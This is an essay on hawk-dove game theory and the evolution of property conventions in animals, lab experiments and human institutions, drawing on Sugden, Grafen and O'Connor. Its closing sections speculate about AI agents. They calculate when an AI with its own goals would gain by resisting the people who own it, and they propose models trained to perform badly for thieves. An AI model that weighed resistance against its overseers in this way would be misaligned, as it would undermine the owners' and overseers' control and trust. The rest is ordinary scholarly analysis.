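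There was also little sign that the contested bit of wall was worth anything. The spiders stalked prey from more than 10 cm away and stayed in one place for an average of about six minutes. Those sitting still won equally often whether they were hungry or full. Jacques and Dill were still cautious, because some spiders in the field kept to a limited area and might have gained from knowing it well. The spiders may also have responded to movement rather than to who had arrived first, though that too would be a convention.

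In other species, strength and motivation affect who wins as well as possession. When Krebs, in *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)*, removed pairs of birds and released them after replacements had settled in, the original and replacement pairs fought longer and more physically than established neighbours did. The replacements were more likely to win the longer they had been there. This pattern makes sense if both pairs consider themselves owners and the newcomers gradually have more to lose, but a fixed rule that the current holder wins would not produce it. *The Effects of Residency and Body Size on Contest Initiation and Outcome* reports that small resident tawny dragon lizards often beat larger intruders, yet many contests escalated to wrestling, which a settled convention should have prevented.

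Kokko and colleagues think this kind of evidence understates the role of convention. If intruders respect ownership, most will leave before anything like a fight begins, and researchers who study fights will miss them. One study of cichlid fish excluded the 95% of encounters in which the intruder retreated without a fight. Finding that owners are stronger does not settle the question either, since strong animals would accumulate as owners with or without a convention. But Kokko and colleagues concede that Kemp and Wiklund's butterflies fit a population with no respect for ownership. Contests always began at once, and stronger males may simply have won.

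### Evidence from the laboratory

With people, an experimenter can make sure that possession brings no advantage in strength or payoff. Fabbri and colleagues had 474 participants, most of them university students, play hawk–dove for 30 rounds in groups of six, changing partners every round. The prize was 50 tokens, and the loser of a fight paid 100. Two doves each got 15, since sharing carried a small cost. Players with no way to tell each other apart would play hawk seven times in twelve and average 6.25 tokens (the paper gives 7.5). Following either convention would raise the average to 25.

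Before each contest, something distinguished the two players. It differed across five treatments:

| Treatment | What set one player apart | How the player got it |
|---|---|---|
| Gift | Holding the 50 tokens | By chance |
| Labor | Holding the 50 tokens | By moving more on-screen sliders into position |
| Treasure Trove | Holding the 50 tokens | By being first to find and enter a hidden code |
| Lucky Red | A colour | By chance |
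| Master Red | A colour | By being first to find and enter a hidden code |

The instructions never mentioned owners, intruders or property, and the two strategies were labelled "A" and "B". In theory, any of the five differences could have supported either convention.

In practice, possession supported only the bourgeois convention. In all three treatments where a player held the tokens, holders fought more often than their opponents, and none of the three moved towards the anti-bourgeois convention. Holders were most willing to fight in the Labor treatment, followed closely by those in Treasure Trove. When colours were assigned by chance, only one of 15 groups showed a clear convention of any kind.

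The experiment is better evidence for earned possession than for possession as such. Players who had won a colour in the treasure hunt but held no tokens were about as successful at getting others to yield as players who had earned the tokens. Isolating possession requires comparing Gift with Lucky Red, where chance decided everything. The estimate for owner-favouring coordination was higher in Gift, but Fabbri and colleagues do not report a significant difference between the two. (Their method somewhat favoured Lucky Red, because they counted as "possessor" whichever colour had won more often in the first ten rounds.) The reverse pattern, in which the possessor yields, was much more common in Lucky Red. Holding something by luck seems to have made people unlikely to treat the holder as the one who should yield, but not very ready to respect the holder.

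The participants had also grown up with property. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that possession is culturally loaded in a way that colours are not, though they point to studies in which young children defend what they hold and respect what others hold. Their experiment cannot distinguish an inborn disposition from one learned early in life.

Although random colours failed, people can evidently learn an arbitrary rule if they get enough feedback, and they need less when the rule is based on possession. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, let players adjust their choices continuously over periods of 120 seconds. When everyone belonged to a single population, play settled close to the mixed equilibrium. When the experimenters divided the same players into two populations and matched each person with someone from the other, play moved towards a very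 unequal pattern in which one side fought and the other yielded. In Lucky Red, players' colours changed from round to round, and they had only 30 rounds to learn what the colours meant.

### How arbitrary the rule is

Owners win in more species and more laboratory groups than intruders do, which we wouldn't expect if possession were as arbitrary a cue as facing the sun. But owners don't win only because they are stronger or care more, since possession also affected how zebra spiders behaved on a bare wall and how students behaved when their payoffs were the same in both roles. Possession is a convention in the sense that the opposite rule could also keep the peace, as it does in some populations in several of the models, but the two rules are far from equally likely.

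The reason owners win probably varies from case to case. Moving takes effort, intruders who wait can find vacancies, and each owner faces many possible intruders. People also have ideas about who deserves a thing, and the holder stands out, which is the feature Robert Sugden's account of human property relies on. But in theory, intruders have a better chance where the loser has other places to go, or where taking is easy and owners have no reputation for fighting back. Many people follow both the owner-wins and intruder-wins rules, giving a guest the best chair but expecting to keep the house.

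## Sugden's account of human property

The students who respected possession in the laboratory had grown up with property, so their behaviour cannot show how people first came to respect it. In *Property*, a chapter of *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (first published in 1986), Sugden (2005) starts from Hume's answer that the rules grew slowly out of people's dealings with one another. He asks whether self-enforcing rules could have evolved without formal law among people concerned only with their own interests.

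### From inheriting a strategy to learning one

Sugden keeps the hawk–dove game but changes two parts of it. As Krier explains in *The Evolution of Property Rights* (2008), payoffs now measure utility (how much a person values an outcome) instead of the number of offspring, which biologists used. Strategies now spread because people learn from experience and imitate what works. People choose based on what they expect others to do, and nobody chooses a rule for the group.

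Maynard Smith doubted that the game suited people. Krier quotes him calling utility "a somewhat artificial and uncomfortable concept" and questioning whether human beings always behave rationally. The doubt about rationality does little to weaken Sugden's version, which only needs people to notice how others behave and move towards whatever has been working better. Grimalda (2001), in *A Survey on the Nature, Reasons for Compliance and Emergence of Social Norms*, describes this process as slow because the players have limited powers of reasoning.

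*Property as Emergent Order* (Grimalda and Crawford, 2022) presents the argument with payoffs that amount to V = 2 and C = 6. Players who cannot tell each other apart then fight one time in three and average 2/3. Suppose people come to think that whoever arrives first at a resource fights a little more often, say 40% of the time. A latecomer who believes this expects 0.4 from fighting and 0.6 from yielding, so latecomers yield more. Once latecomers fight only a quarter of the time, a first-comer averages 1 by fighting and 0.75 by yielding, so first-comers fight more. Each change encourages the other, until first-comers always fight and latecomers always yield.

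The belief that starts this process does not have to be true. Crawford cites an experiment in which Shaun Hargreaves Heap and Yanis Varoufakis labelled hawk–dove players "red" or "blue" at random. Players of neither colour had any reason to be more aggressive, yet a convention based on colour formed. In the experiment by Fabbri and colleagues, however, random colours mostly failed to produce a convention.

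### Driftwood

Sugden's *Spontaneous Order* (1989) describes an unwritten rule that people once followed in a fishing village on the Yorkshire coast. After a storm, the first person onto a stretch of shore following high tide could take whatever driftwood he wanted, and later arrivals did not interfere. He gathered the wood into piles above the high-tide line and placed two stones on top of each. The piles were then his to carry away when he chose, but he lost his right to any pile he left there for two more high tides.

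The gatherer has a right to the wood before he touches any of it, because he only has to be first onto the shore. The court in *Pierson v. Post* was stricter, holding that chasing a fox was not enough to make it the hunter's property. But it is easy to see who is first on an empty beach, and giving that person all the wood on the stretch prevents a separate quarrel over every plank.

The two stones on top of a heap let the person who gathered the wood go home without losing his claim. In the basic hawk–dove game, an owner has to be present to fight, but on this shore people respected a claim even when nobody was there to defend it. The stones showed that a person had gathered the wood, since the sea might heap it up but would not put two stones on top. Anyone who wanted to claim loose wood dishonestly would still have to collect it first. Krier reports a similar suggestion by the economist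 Samuel Bowles that a tilled and planted field can stand in for the farmer's presence, since few people would do that much work just to fake a claim.

A mark of this kind works only among people who read it the same way. According to Crawford, someone in Chicago who clears snow from a kerbside parking space and leaves garden furniture in it can keep the space until the thaw. In New York, the same person would lose both the space and the furniture.

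The time limit deals with piles that nobody comes back for. It is set by the high tides, which nobody can alter. They are a little over twelve hours apart, so a gatherer has about a day. Without a limit, he could put stones on more wood than he could carry, and a neighbour would have to guess whether he had given up on it. Two people who guessed differently might fight.

### Why possession stands out

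Like the bare game, Sugden's version has more than one stable outcome. A village could have given the wood to the last person to arrive, or to the oldest. Sugden thinks that players who were perfectly rational but completely inexperienced could not work out which rule to follow. In passages Collins quotes in *Spontaneous order* (2013), he objects to classical game theory placing each player alone in a room, knowing only what the other wants and that the other is rational. Ordinary people do better because their shared experiences make some solutions more prominent than others.

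This prominence is also called salience. The economist Thomas Schelling demonstrated it by asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Crawford suggests that they chose Grand Central because they were students at Yale, and trains from there arrived at that station. This explanation supports Sugden's view that prominence comes largely from shared experience.

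A convention that people already follow in one setting may be prominent in others that resemble it. Sugden gives the example of a bridge on his way to work that is too narrow for two cars. The first time he met another driver there, he expected the car closer to the bridge to go first, by analogy with "first come, first served", and he was right. He compares rival conventions to seedlings in a crowded plot. Any of them could last once fully grown, so the one that takes root fastest wins.

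Analogy explains how respect for first-comers might spread from queues to bridges and beaches, but not how it began. To explain its origin, Sugden uses Hume's idea that people looking for a way to assign things to persons would naturally build on some existing connection between the two. Sugden illustrates this with a puzzle, which Smith (2014) describes in *The Elements of Possession*. Two people who cannot communicate each join a black circle to one of several scattered white circles, and they win money if they pick the same one. The nearest white circle is the obvious choice, just as the person holding a thing or standing next to it is the obvious choice for its owner.

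A convention must also be easy to apply. Sugden imagines a rule that gives the disputed thing to the more beautiful of two people. Each would have to guess what the other finds beautiful, and wrong guesses would lead to fights. Crawford explains that people would soon settle on a cruder sign that is hard to mistake, such as height. The sign should also be hard to fake. If blondes always won, everybody would dye their hair, and the rule would no longer prevent fights. A rule that favoured the needier person might be morally attractive, but need is easy to misjudge and easy to fake. According to Krier, Sugden concludes that conventions must be "crude and robust" to work.

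Possession meets these standards well, since people can usually see who has a thing and it is hard to pretend to have it. Krier lists two more of Sugden's reasons. The first is that people have often worked for what they hold, and people tend to think that work deserves a reward. The results for earned tokens in the experiment by Fabbri and colleagues fit this reason. The second is that humans may share the innate sense of possession found in many other animals.

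Smith thinks that usefulness contributes to salience. Someone who catches a fish gets the fish, not the shoal or the ocean, partly because everyone knows what a fish is and partly because dividing the sea's contents this way is practical. He also draws on a theory by the economist Yoram Barzel, which predicts that people will recognise whoever can most affect what a resource yields as having the strongest claim to it. In simple situations, that is usually the person nearest the resource or in control of it. So possession may have become the rule partly because it leaves things with people who can use them.

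### Dividing the North Sea

In *Possession*, the next chapter of the book, Sugden (2005) begins with the oil and gas discovered under the North Sea, which nobody possessed at the time. The possible claimants were states, most of which could seriously harm most of the others, so they needed a division that they would all broadly accept. Sugden treats this as a many-player version of the division game, in which each player claims a share and conflict follows if the claims add up to more than the whole.

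With two players, an equal split is stable, but so is 80–20. If one side is sure to insist on 80, asking for more than 20 would only lead to conflict. As in hawk–dove, the players need to rely on something outside the game to know which division to expect.

The North Sea states mostly divided the seabed by nearness. Relying on a 1958 Geneva convention on the continental shelf, they drew lines at equal distances from their coasts, so that each patch went to the closest country. Britain and Norway ended up with most of the oil. A division by population would have given Norway very little. The states could read distances off a chart, whereas they could have argued for years about any division according to need.

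West Germany refused to accept lines drawn by nearness, because its coast bends inwards between those of Denmark and the Netherlands and such lines reduced its share. The International Court of Justice (1969) decided that this equidistance rule did not bind West Germany. One judge wrote that the parties had said little about their real interest, which was obviously the oil and gas. The stakes were high enough for West Germany to challenge the prominent rule, though it did so in court and not by force.

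### Whether property needs an enforcer

Sugden is confident that people can do without an enforcer partly because of how they drive. In *Spontaneous Order*, he points out that British drivers break the laws on seat belts and even on drunken driving, yet almost always keep left. They would do so without police, since driving on the right would endanger them. Property is a harder case because people can gain by breaking the convention, for example by taking an unguarded pile of driftwood.

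The driftwood was never property under the definition that Hodgson uses in *Much of the ‘Economics of Property Rights’ Devalues Property and Legal Rights* (2015), because no legal authority recognised or enforced the gatherer's right to it. Hodgson accepts that norms of possession can form without a state, and that people lived without states for most of human history, but he objects when economists call these norms "property rights".

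Hodgson denies that this is only a dispute about words. A landowner can use land as security for a loan because a legal system records who owns it and will transfer it to the lender if the borrower defaults. A lender would not accept a pile of wood that anyone may take after two tides. Hodgson also argues that shared habits can uphold customs in a small community, but that large societies with complicated laws need people to be willing to obey an authority they consider legitimate. The success of a rule in a fishing village therefore does not show that the same kind of rule would work among millions of strangers.

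Pagano, in *Property, Possession and Knowledge*, doubts that the game can secure even possession, because he thinks valuable resources are often worth a fight, especially for the strong. With V = 2 and C = 6, anyone who wins more than three fights in four does better by attacking an owner than by leaving. A rival who wins nine in ten gains an average of 1.2 per attack. Neighbours could deter him by threatening a penalty larger than 1.2, but one of them would have to impose it, and nobody in the game has a reason to. Pagano calls the missing enforcer an "Eagle" and argues that no Eagle can evolve from contests between hawks and doves.

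Crawford's partial answer is that few people are strong enough to feel safe, since weaker people can attack by stealth or join forces, as Hobbes observed. A young man who robs a frail pensioner will also meet opponents who are bigger than he is. If he thought ahead, he might see that respecting possession serves him better in the long run. But Crawford admits that some people don't think ahead, and that the criminal law is needed to deter them.

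Some theories of property begin with an authority that enforces it. Krier asks how people who could not cooperate well enough to share a resource could have cooperated well enough to set up a government. A convention avoids this difficulty because nobody has to agree to it. It also requires little intelligence, so Krier thinks respect for possession probably came long before humans could design institutions.

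Sugden thinks conventions can explain why people respect what someone is holding. With marks like the two stones, they can also explain lasting claims that include the right to use a thing, keep others away from it and pass it on. But he thinks the many kinds of lease, future interest and restriction in modern property law are far too intricate for a crude and robust rule to explain.

Conventions of possession are also at risk when a resource becomes more valuable, because nobody has a reason to yield once the prize is worth more than the harm from losing a fight. Yet property rules sometimes grow stricter as a resource's value rises. Krier discusses an example from the economist Harold Demsetz, in which Indigenous hunters on Canada's Labrador Peninsula divided shared land into family territories after European traders increased the demand for beaver fur. People who can organise themselves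 may respond to scarcity with new rules, but the hawk–dove game does not include that possibility. In Krier's view, governing authorities eventually provided the enforcement and the more complex rules, and neither kind of theory explains where those authorities came from.

In Smith's account, possession is a rule that is easy to apply in everyday situations that recur often and have low stakes, such as choosing seats in a theatre. The law borrows these customs and makes them more formal so that they can guide strangers, and it replaces them with registered title where precision is worth the expense. Possession remains the default everywhere else. English law even protects a thief's possession in some circumstances. Crawford cites a case in which a man recovered a stolen car from the police because their power to keep it had expired.

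Pagano's objection is therefore strongest where the prize is valuable or one side is much stronger, and Hodgson's is strongest where people need to borrow, lease or deal with strangers. Neither gives much reason to doubt Sugden's explanation of the driftwood, which had modest value and lay on a beach where the same people met after every storm. An enforcer would also need a way to know whom to defend, and a convention of possession provides one.

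### How an expectation becomes an obligation

Fear of a fight explains only part of why people left the marked piles alone. The legal scholar Carol Rose, whose criticism Crawford discusses, argues that property depends on respect for things that nobody is guarding. Most people don't steal even when they could get away with it, and they disapprove of those who do.

Hume explained the disapproval by sympathy, through which people share the distress of a victim they have never met. Sugden finds this psychologically implausible and explains it by expectations instead. When almost everyone follows a rule, each person can reasonably expect others to follow it too. Crawford quotes Sugden's "principle of co-operation", which holds that if I do my part in a way that accommodates you and you fail to do yours, I have a legitimate complaint. People who jump a queue provoke this complaint even from those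 who would have had a long wait anyway.

Grimalda describes a further step, which Sugden added in a 1998 paper. People dislike being resented, so they feel uncomfortable about committing a breach that they know others would resent. They now feel a duty to meet the expectation, and this may deter them from a breach when no fight is likely.

In hawk–dove, the first-comer is mainly the one with reason to complain when the other player breaks the rule. If a latecomer fights, a first-comer who relied on the rule averages −2 when he expected 2. If the first-comer breaks the rule by offering to share, the latecomer gets 1 when he expected nothing, so he has no grievance. The duty to follow the rule therefore falls mainly on the latecomer, who can tolerate it because he may be first on another day.

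Sugden describes how people come to feel obliged to follow a rule, which does not show that they are right to feel so. The rule doesn't have to be fair to begin with. Crawford quotes him as writing that a convention "does not become a norm because it is seen to be fair". People first get used to the rule, then judge one another's fairness by it.

Sugden also differs from Hume in accepting that some people may be worse off under a convention than they would be without one. In the game, this happens to anyone who is rarely the owner. For example, a villager who lives far from the shore might seldom be the first to reach it. She still does better to follow the rule as long as everyone else does, and her neighbours will blame her if she doesn't.

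A convention can survive even when another would be better for the players as a group. Crawford gives the example of a junction where drivers on one road always give way to those on the other. After a freight depot opens nearby, the road whose drivers must give way fills with heavy lorries, and the old rule becomes wasteful. In his example, the two drivers get 6 between them under the worse rule and 13 under the better one. But any driver who switched alone would risk a crash, so everyone has to change at once, and a new law can make that happen.

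## Conventions under which the same side always loses

A latecomer to Sugden's beach can hope to be first after the next storm, but someone whom the rule always puts last seems to have no reason to follow it. Theorists disagree about whether he would follow it anyway, and the answer depends largely on what he could lose by fighting.

### Changing places

The bourgeois result applies to players who switch between owning and intruding. Maynard Smith and Parker treat the genes that determine an animal's strategy as independent of the genes that affect its role, so the same animal may own a territory in one contest and intrude in the next. A strategy must therefore cover both roles, and its payoff is an average over them. Some of the best evidence also comes from animals that switch roles, such as Kummer's baboons and Jacques and Dill's zebra spiders.

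Maynard Smith and Parker also noticed that a lasting feature of the body, such as skin colour, could settle contests. Animals of one colour would then usually have the better role, and natural selection would favour that colour. Maynard Smith and Parker pursue only one part of this problem, bluffing by animals that look stronger than they are. The inequality fades if the winning colour spreads to nearly every animal, but the losers go on losing if neither they nor their descendants can acquire it.

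A player who is always the intruder can still do better by yielding than by fighting. With V = 4 and C = 6, yielding gives the intruder 0 in every contest, while fighting an owner who fights back gives an average of −1. The two-population experiment by Oprea, Henwood and Friedman showed that people can learn such a one-sided pattern.

A convention under which the same side always loses can survive if V and C never change. Grafen objects that respect for ownership changes both.

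### The desperado effect

Grafen defines the harm from losing a fight, C, as the number of offspring an animal can expect if it retreats minus the number it can expect if it fights and loses. If an animal can expect few offspring after retreating, C is small even when losing means death.

Suppose that winning a territory would add V = 4 to any animal's expected offspring, that the loser of a fight dies, and that each side is equally likely to win. An animal that could expect 6 offspring after retreating would gain 4 by winning and lose 6 by dying. Fighting would leave it 1 worse off on average, so it yields. An animal that could expect only 1 offspring after retreating would gain 4 or lose 1, so fighting would leave it 1.5 better off on average.

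Respect for ownership pushes animals without territories towards the second position, because they have to wait for a vacancy. If only owners breed and there are no vacancies, C is zero.

Respect for ownership also raises V, the value of holding a territory, because owners keep their territories longer. If a territory produces one offspring a season, holding it is worth about 2 offspring when rivals evict its holder every second season on average, and about 10 when they do so only once in ten seasons. The bourgeois strategy is stable only while V is less than C, the harm from losing a fight, so the more faithfully a population follows the strategy, the closer it comes to becoming unstable. In a population that ignores ownership, a loser has more reason to avoid injury because it may hold a territory later.

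Grafen lists three conditions under which bourgeois breaks down:

- Territories last for some time.
- An animal needs a territory to reproduce.
- Vacant territories are rare.

Small departures from these conditions make little difference. The speckled wood butterfly departs from all three. A patch of sunlight may be gone in two hours, new patches keep appearing, and some mating probably happens elsewhere. A male that retreats gives up little and will soon have another chance, so Grafen accepts that the butterflies could follow an ownership convention, although later experiments suggest they do not. He makes a similar argument about male lions, which Maynard Smith had described as respecting one another's possession of females in heat. A lion needs access to females in general, but any one fight is over only one of them. Grafen concludes that bourgeois can be stable only where the outcome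 of a contest does not matter much to the animals.

His argument also covers owners who really are stronger. An animal that wins with probability x gains from fighting if x is greater than C/(V + C). If V = 4, an animal with 6 to lose needs a better than 60% chance of winning, but one with 1 to lose needs only better than 20%. An animal with nothing to lose will fight at any odds above zero, so owners cannot keep it away just by showing that they would probably win.

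Grafen suggests that intruders so often seem to give way because many of them are looking for information. An animal looking for a vacancy has to find out whether a territory is occupied, and one that intends to fight will test several owners to find the weakest. Each of these visits ends with the intruder leaving, so an observer will record many apparent victories for owners and very few serious fights, even though the serious fights may decide who holds the territories. Grafen presents this as a possibility that biologists would need to test, and he admits that an animal's future prospects are very difficult to measure.

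Kokko and colleagues reply that desperation affects owners too. An owner that loses its territory is left without one, so it has as much to gain by keeping the territory as an intruder has by taking it. In the example, an owner whose prospects after retreating are worth 1 also gains 1.5 on average by fighting a determined intruder. Grafen had made a similar point. Desperation alone would therefore make everyone fight, and it does not explain why either side would be more aggressive. In their own model, Kokko and colleagues found that everyone fought when animals without territories died young and had few chances to find one, while owners lived long.

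### Which differences are divisive

Differences other than ownership can also produce desperadoes. Grafen calls an asymmetry divisive if respect for it creates a class of individuals who, from some point in their lives, will always be on the losing side.

Adult size is a divisive way to settle contests. If the larger animal always wins by convention, the smallest adult loses every time, because it will not grow any larger. Where only winners breed, the smallest adult has no reason to respect the rule.

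Age is not divisive if the older animal wins. The youngest yields to everyone, but if it survives it will one day be the oldest. Fighting now would risk the offspring it can expect later, so it does better to wait. A rule that the younger animal wins would be divisive, because an animal that has grown old would lose for the rest of its life and would have no reason to avoid injury.

This argument depends on whether an individual can expect to win in the future, not on how many contests it has already lost. An apprentice has a reason to put up with years of taking orders if he will become a master, and loses that reason if he learns that he never will. The same asymmetry can also be divisive in one place and harmless in another. An intruder soon becomes an owner where vacancies are common, but may never become one where there are none.

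David Hume described something like the desperado effect in people. In *Of Justice*, a section of his second *Enquiry* (1751), he argues that the rules of property lapse when keeping them would mean ruin. After a shipwreck, people may seize anything that could save them, no matter who owned it before, and the starving inhabitants of a besieged city would not let themselves die to respect one another's property. Like Grafen, Hume thinks a rule loses its force for those who can expect nothing from keeping it, but he is making a moral claim, that such people do no wrong, whereas Grafen predicts what animals will do.

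### Losers who are too weak to resist

Hume also describes losers who could not rebel even if they had nothing to lose. He imagines a species of rational creatures living among human beings, too weak in body and mind to resist or to make people feel the effects of their resentment. He thinks people would have a duty of humanity to treat these creatures gently but would owe them nothing as a matter of justice, and the creatures could have no property. They would have to give up whatever people wanted: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions."

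In terms of the game, the creatures have zero chance of winning. A desperado fights at any odds above zero, but at zero it has nothing to gain by fighting, however little it has to lose. The stronger side gets the whole of V whether the creature yields or fights, so it needs no rule about when to hold back. This arrangement is not a convention in the sense used so far, because no other pattern could have worked. The opposite rule, under which people yield to the creatures, would collapse as soon as anyone ignored it.

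Hume considers three groups that might be in this position. He thinks animals plainly are. He writes that Europeans' great superiority over the native peoples of America "tempted us to imagine" that those peoples were too, and led Europeans to throw off justice and even humanity in dealing with them. His wording suggests he thought the Europeans were mistaken. The third group is women, who in many nations could own nothing. Hume says men acting together are strong enough to maintain this "severe tyranny", but women can commonly break up the men's alliance by persuasion and charm, and so come to share in the rights of society.

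The case of women shows that Hume's condition is harder to meet than it looks. A group that would lose any fight can still have something the stronger side wants but cannot take by force, such as affection or willing help, whereas the creatures in Hume's thought experiment have nothing of the kind. The stronger side may also be an alliance whose members do better by breaking with it. Hume thinks that rules of justice spread in a similar way, from families to societies and then between societies, as people find it useful to deal with one another.

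### Winners who are too strong to need the rule

Some individuals may be strong enough to ignore a convention that everyone else still needs. Foley, Smead and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding the bullies*, studied this with a version of the simulation in which agents visit one another and play hawk–dove as visitor and host. They ranked the agents by strength, and when two hawks meet, the stronger now gets a reward, f, and the other gets nothing.

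An agent that outranks all its opponents has no reason to yield if winning a fight is worth at least as much as giving way. In the main example, two doves get 0.6 each and a dove that gives way to a hawk gets 0.4, so the threshold for f, the payoff from winning a fight, is 0.4. Below that, even the strongest agent does better to yield to a hawk than to fight it. Once f reaches 0.4, the strongest agent does at least as well by fighting, whatever its opponents do.

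When agents met at random and f was below the threshold, every population settled on one of the two conventions. Above the threshold, the top agents became bullies that played hawk at home and away. The rest kept to a convention for some time. Even the weakest could gain from it, because middle-ranked agents that had learned to yield at home to strong visitors also yielded to weak ones. In populations of 20, the convention collapsed when f was about 0.7, and the top half then always fought while the bottom half always yielded.

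Letting agents choose whom to visit solved this problem. They learned to avoid bullies, and most of the population kept its convention however large f was. Bullies made up at most about a fifth of the population. The weaker agents did not need to form an alliance, agree on a punishment or even communicate.

Foley and colleagues then made an agent's rank depend on what it had accumulated. As an agent rose, it turned aggressive, lost its visitors, grew poorer and fell in rank. It then learned to yield at home, which attracted visitors again and made it richer. Every agent passed through every rank, so none stayed on the losing side permanently, and over the long run they all earned the same.

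But once f passed the threshold, every population that could choose its partners settled on the rule that the visitor wins, not on respect for ownership. Respect for owners would require outranked agents to yield when visiting, and nearly every agent can find someone weaker to visit. Hosts in the simulation cannot turn anyone away, so a bully can still take from the hosts it visits. Refusing to visit a bully only deprives it of what visitors would have brought. Foley and colleagues acknowledge that bullies are a more serious problem where people cannot change whom they deal with.

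### Labels with no power behind them

One side can also keep losing when the two sides are equally strong. Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, gave simulated agents a label, "dark" or "light", that had no effect on their abilities. Pairs of agents bargained over a prize, each demanding 30%, 50% or 70% of it. If the demands totalled 100% or less, both agents got what they had demanded. Otherwise, neither got anything. The agents remembered what earlier opponents with each label had demanded and usually made the demand that would have done best against them, but occasionally chose at random.

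In some runs with 50 dark and 50 light agents, everyone came to share equally. In another run, agents with the same label were sharing equally after 225 periods, but dark agents demanded 70% from light ones and got it. The two groups differed only in the accidents of their early encounters. In a further run, dark agents dominated light ones in the same way and shared equally among themselves, while light agents quarrelled with one another.

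A light agent in such a population has good reason to ask for only 30%. If its dark opponents always demand 70%, it gets 30% by asking for 30% and nothing by asking for half. Asking for half is worthwhile only if more than 60% of the dark opponents it remembers demanded half or less.

Dark agents would be easier to get to change their demands. Suppose some light agents hold out for half and the rest go on accepting 30%. A dark agent does better to ask for half once more than two in seven of the light opponents it remembers have held out. But a light agent that holds out gives up its 30% each time, and most of the benefit goes to other light agents that meet the same opponent later, so each would rather others did it.

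Axtell and colleagues prove that equal sharing is the most stable state in the very long run, provided that agents remember many encounters, the population is much larger than that number, and random choices are rare. But equal sharing may take too long to arrive to help the light agents. In a version without labels, ten agents who each remembered 13 encounters took more than 100,000 periods on average to move from constant disputes to equal sharing. Class divisions broke down so rarely, even in small populations, that the researchers did not try to measure how long they last.

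O'Connor's *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* (2022) reviews the many models that followed. Without labels, populations tend to arrive at equal shares, because only an equal split lets everyone make the same demand with nothing wasted. Labels make possible other rules that also waste nothing, such as "dark gets more". In hawk–dove, too, one labelled group can end up always yielding to the other.

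How often labels lead to unfairness depends on the model. According to O'Connor, the two groups in Axtell and colleagues' simulation reached the fair division more often than an unfair one. Cochran and O'Connor (2019), in *Inequality and Inequity in the Emergence of Conventions*, found inequity much more likely than equity in simple models of cultural evolution. Results from experiments with people are also mixed. O'Connor notes that people playing the demand game nearly always ask for equal shares, even when they might gain by asking for more, but she cites an experiment in which the smaller of two groups tended to end up worse off.

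The size of a group can affect which side loses. Amadae and Watts (2022), in *Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling*, had 200 agents in two labelled groups play hawk–dove. An agent fought a member of the other group if the share of that group it remembered as having fought was below V/C. This threshold was two-thirds with V = 4 and C = 6, and a tenth with C = 40. The majority tended to win when fights were very harmful, and the minority tended to win when fights did little harm. The majority also did better when all the agents started out more inclined to fight.

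O'Connor explains similar results by the speed of learning. Members of a minority meet the majority more often than the reverse, so they adapt sooner. If the safest response is to yield, they learn to yield before the majority has settled on anything, and the majority then learns to take advantage. Where boldness brings better results, the same speed helps the minority. (In Wood's model the rarer label won when fights were harmful, but there several players contested one resource at once.)

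Differences in power make unfair conventions more likely. O'Connor describes models in which one group has more to fall back on if bargaining fails. Its members gain little by accepting a small share, so they are slow to learn to do so, and the other group usually adapts by asking for less. Only a few members need to be powerful, because those who bargain with them learn to give way to everyone in the group. If a larger share also gives the group more to fall back on later, its advantage can become permanent.

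These conventions require that the losers cannot change their labels. When agents in the models can change labels, those doing badly switch to the favoured one and the unfair rule disappears. The rule is also weaker when labels are hard to read. Powerful groups therefore benefit from markers that are obvious and hard to change. O'Connor and others suggest that this partly explains why race has been a basis for oppression.

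O'Connor notes that the basic models contain no coercion. The philosopher Charles Mills, whose work she discusses, described a "racial contract" that white people made among themselves and that excluded everyone else. The people it excluded are closer to Hume's powerless creatures than to a group that made a bad bargain.

These lasting inequalities are consistent with Grafen's argument. A light agent that accepts 30% would lose that share by resisting, and it may be able to share equally with other light agents. Grafen's desperadoes get almost nothing whether or not they resist. An unequal convention should therefore last longer if it leaves the losing side with something worth keeping.

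### "Human" and "AI" as labels

None of these works discusses AI, so applying them to it is inference. The labels "human" and "AI" are more like adult size than age, since an AI system does not become human over time. But the asymmetry would be divisive only if the label also decided every contest that matters to the AI agent, so that the agent could never expect to win. A rule that always gave an agent's earnings to its human owner would meet this condition, while a rule that favoured whoever held a resource first, human or AI, would not.

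The agent must also have something to lose. Grafen measures payoffs in offspring, and the nearest equivalent for software is success at whatever goals guide its behaviour. An agent that pursues only its owner's goals loses nothing when the owner takes the money it has earned. If an agent had other goals, needed money or computing power to achieve them, and had no other way to get either, it would be in much the same position as an animal without a territory.

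Whether such an agent would resist depends on its chance of success and on what it could expect by complying. With no chance, it would be like Hume's creatures and hold things only by permission. Suppose success would add a resource worth 4 to what it had by complying, and failure would take away everything. If complying was worth 1, it would gain from resisting at any chance above one in five. If complying was worth 6, it would need a chance above three in five. For animals, the value of complying depends on death rates and vacancies, while for AI agents it would depend largely on what people allowed them to keep.

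## Whether treating AI as property sustains itself

Under present practice, a person or company owns an AI agent and whatever the agent holds. If this practice is a convention, nobody should gain by departing from it alone. Whether that is true depends on who is competing for what, and the phrase "AI is property" covers three different contests:

- Two people, or two companies, compete for an AI system.
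- A person and an AI agent compete for something else, such as money or computing power.
- A person and an AI system compete for control of the system itself.

### Two people competing for an AI system

When two people compete for an AI system, the AI is only the prize. Only a taker, such as a thief or a rival company, could gain by departing from present practice. The AI's preferences, if it has any, matter only if they change what the taker would gain.

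Hamadryas baboons, the species in Kummer's experiment on possession, show how that can happen. In later laboratory tests, researchers let six males and six females choose among possible partners, then measured how far a rival male respected a given pair. A rival's restraint did not depend on how much either male liked the female. But middle- and low-ranking rivals were more likely to respect a pair if the female strongly preferred her present partner. The two highest-ranking males did not follow this pattern.

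The researchers suggested that a female who prefers her present partner is not worth the trouble of taking, because a male who takes her has to keep herding her and may still lose her. This lowers V in the hawk–dove game. Suppose a prize is worth 8 to a taker and the loser of a fight loses 6. A rival who fights the owner then gains 1 on average, so rivals fight. If the prize's resistance reduces the winner's gain by 4, V falls to 4, a rival who fights loses 1 on average, and rivals leave the owner alone. A colony of six males is a small sample, but the logic does not depend on it. The female affects which male keeps her, though neither male yields to her.

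An AI system could have the same kind of influence. If a developer trained a model to work badly for anyone who stole it, thieves would have less reason to steal it. This would not require the model to have any feelings about its owner, and it would protect the owner's claim without giving the model a claim of its own.

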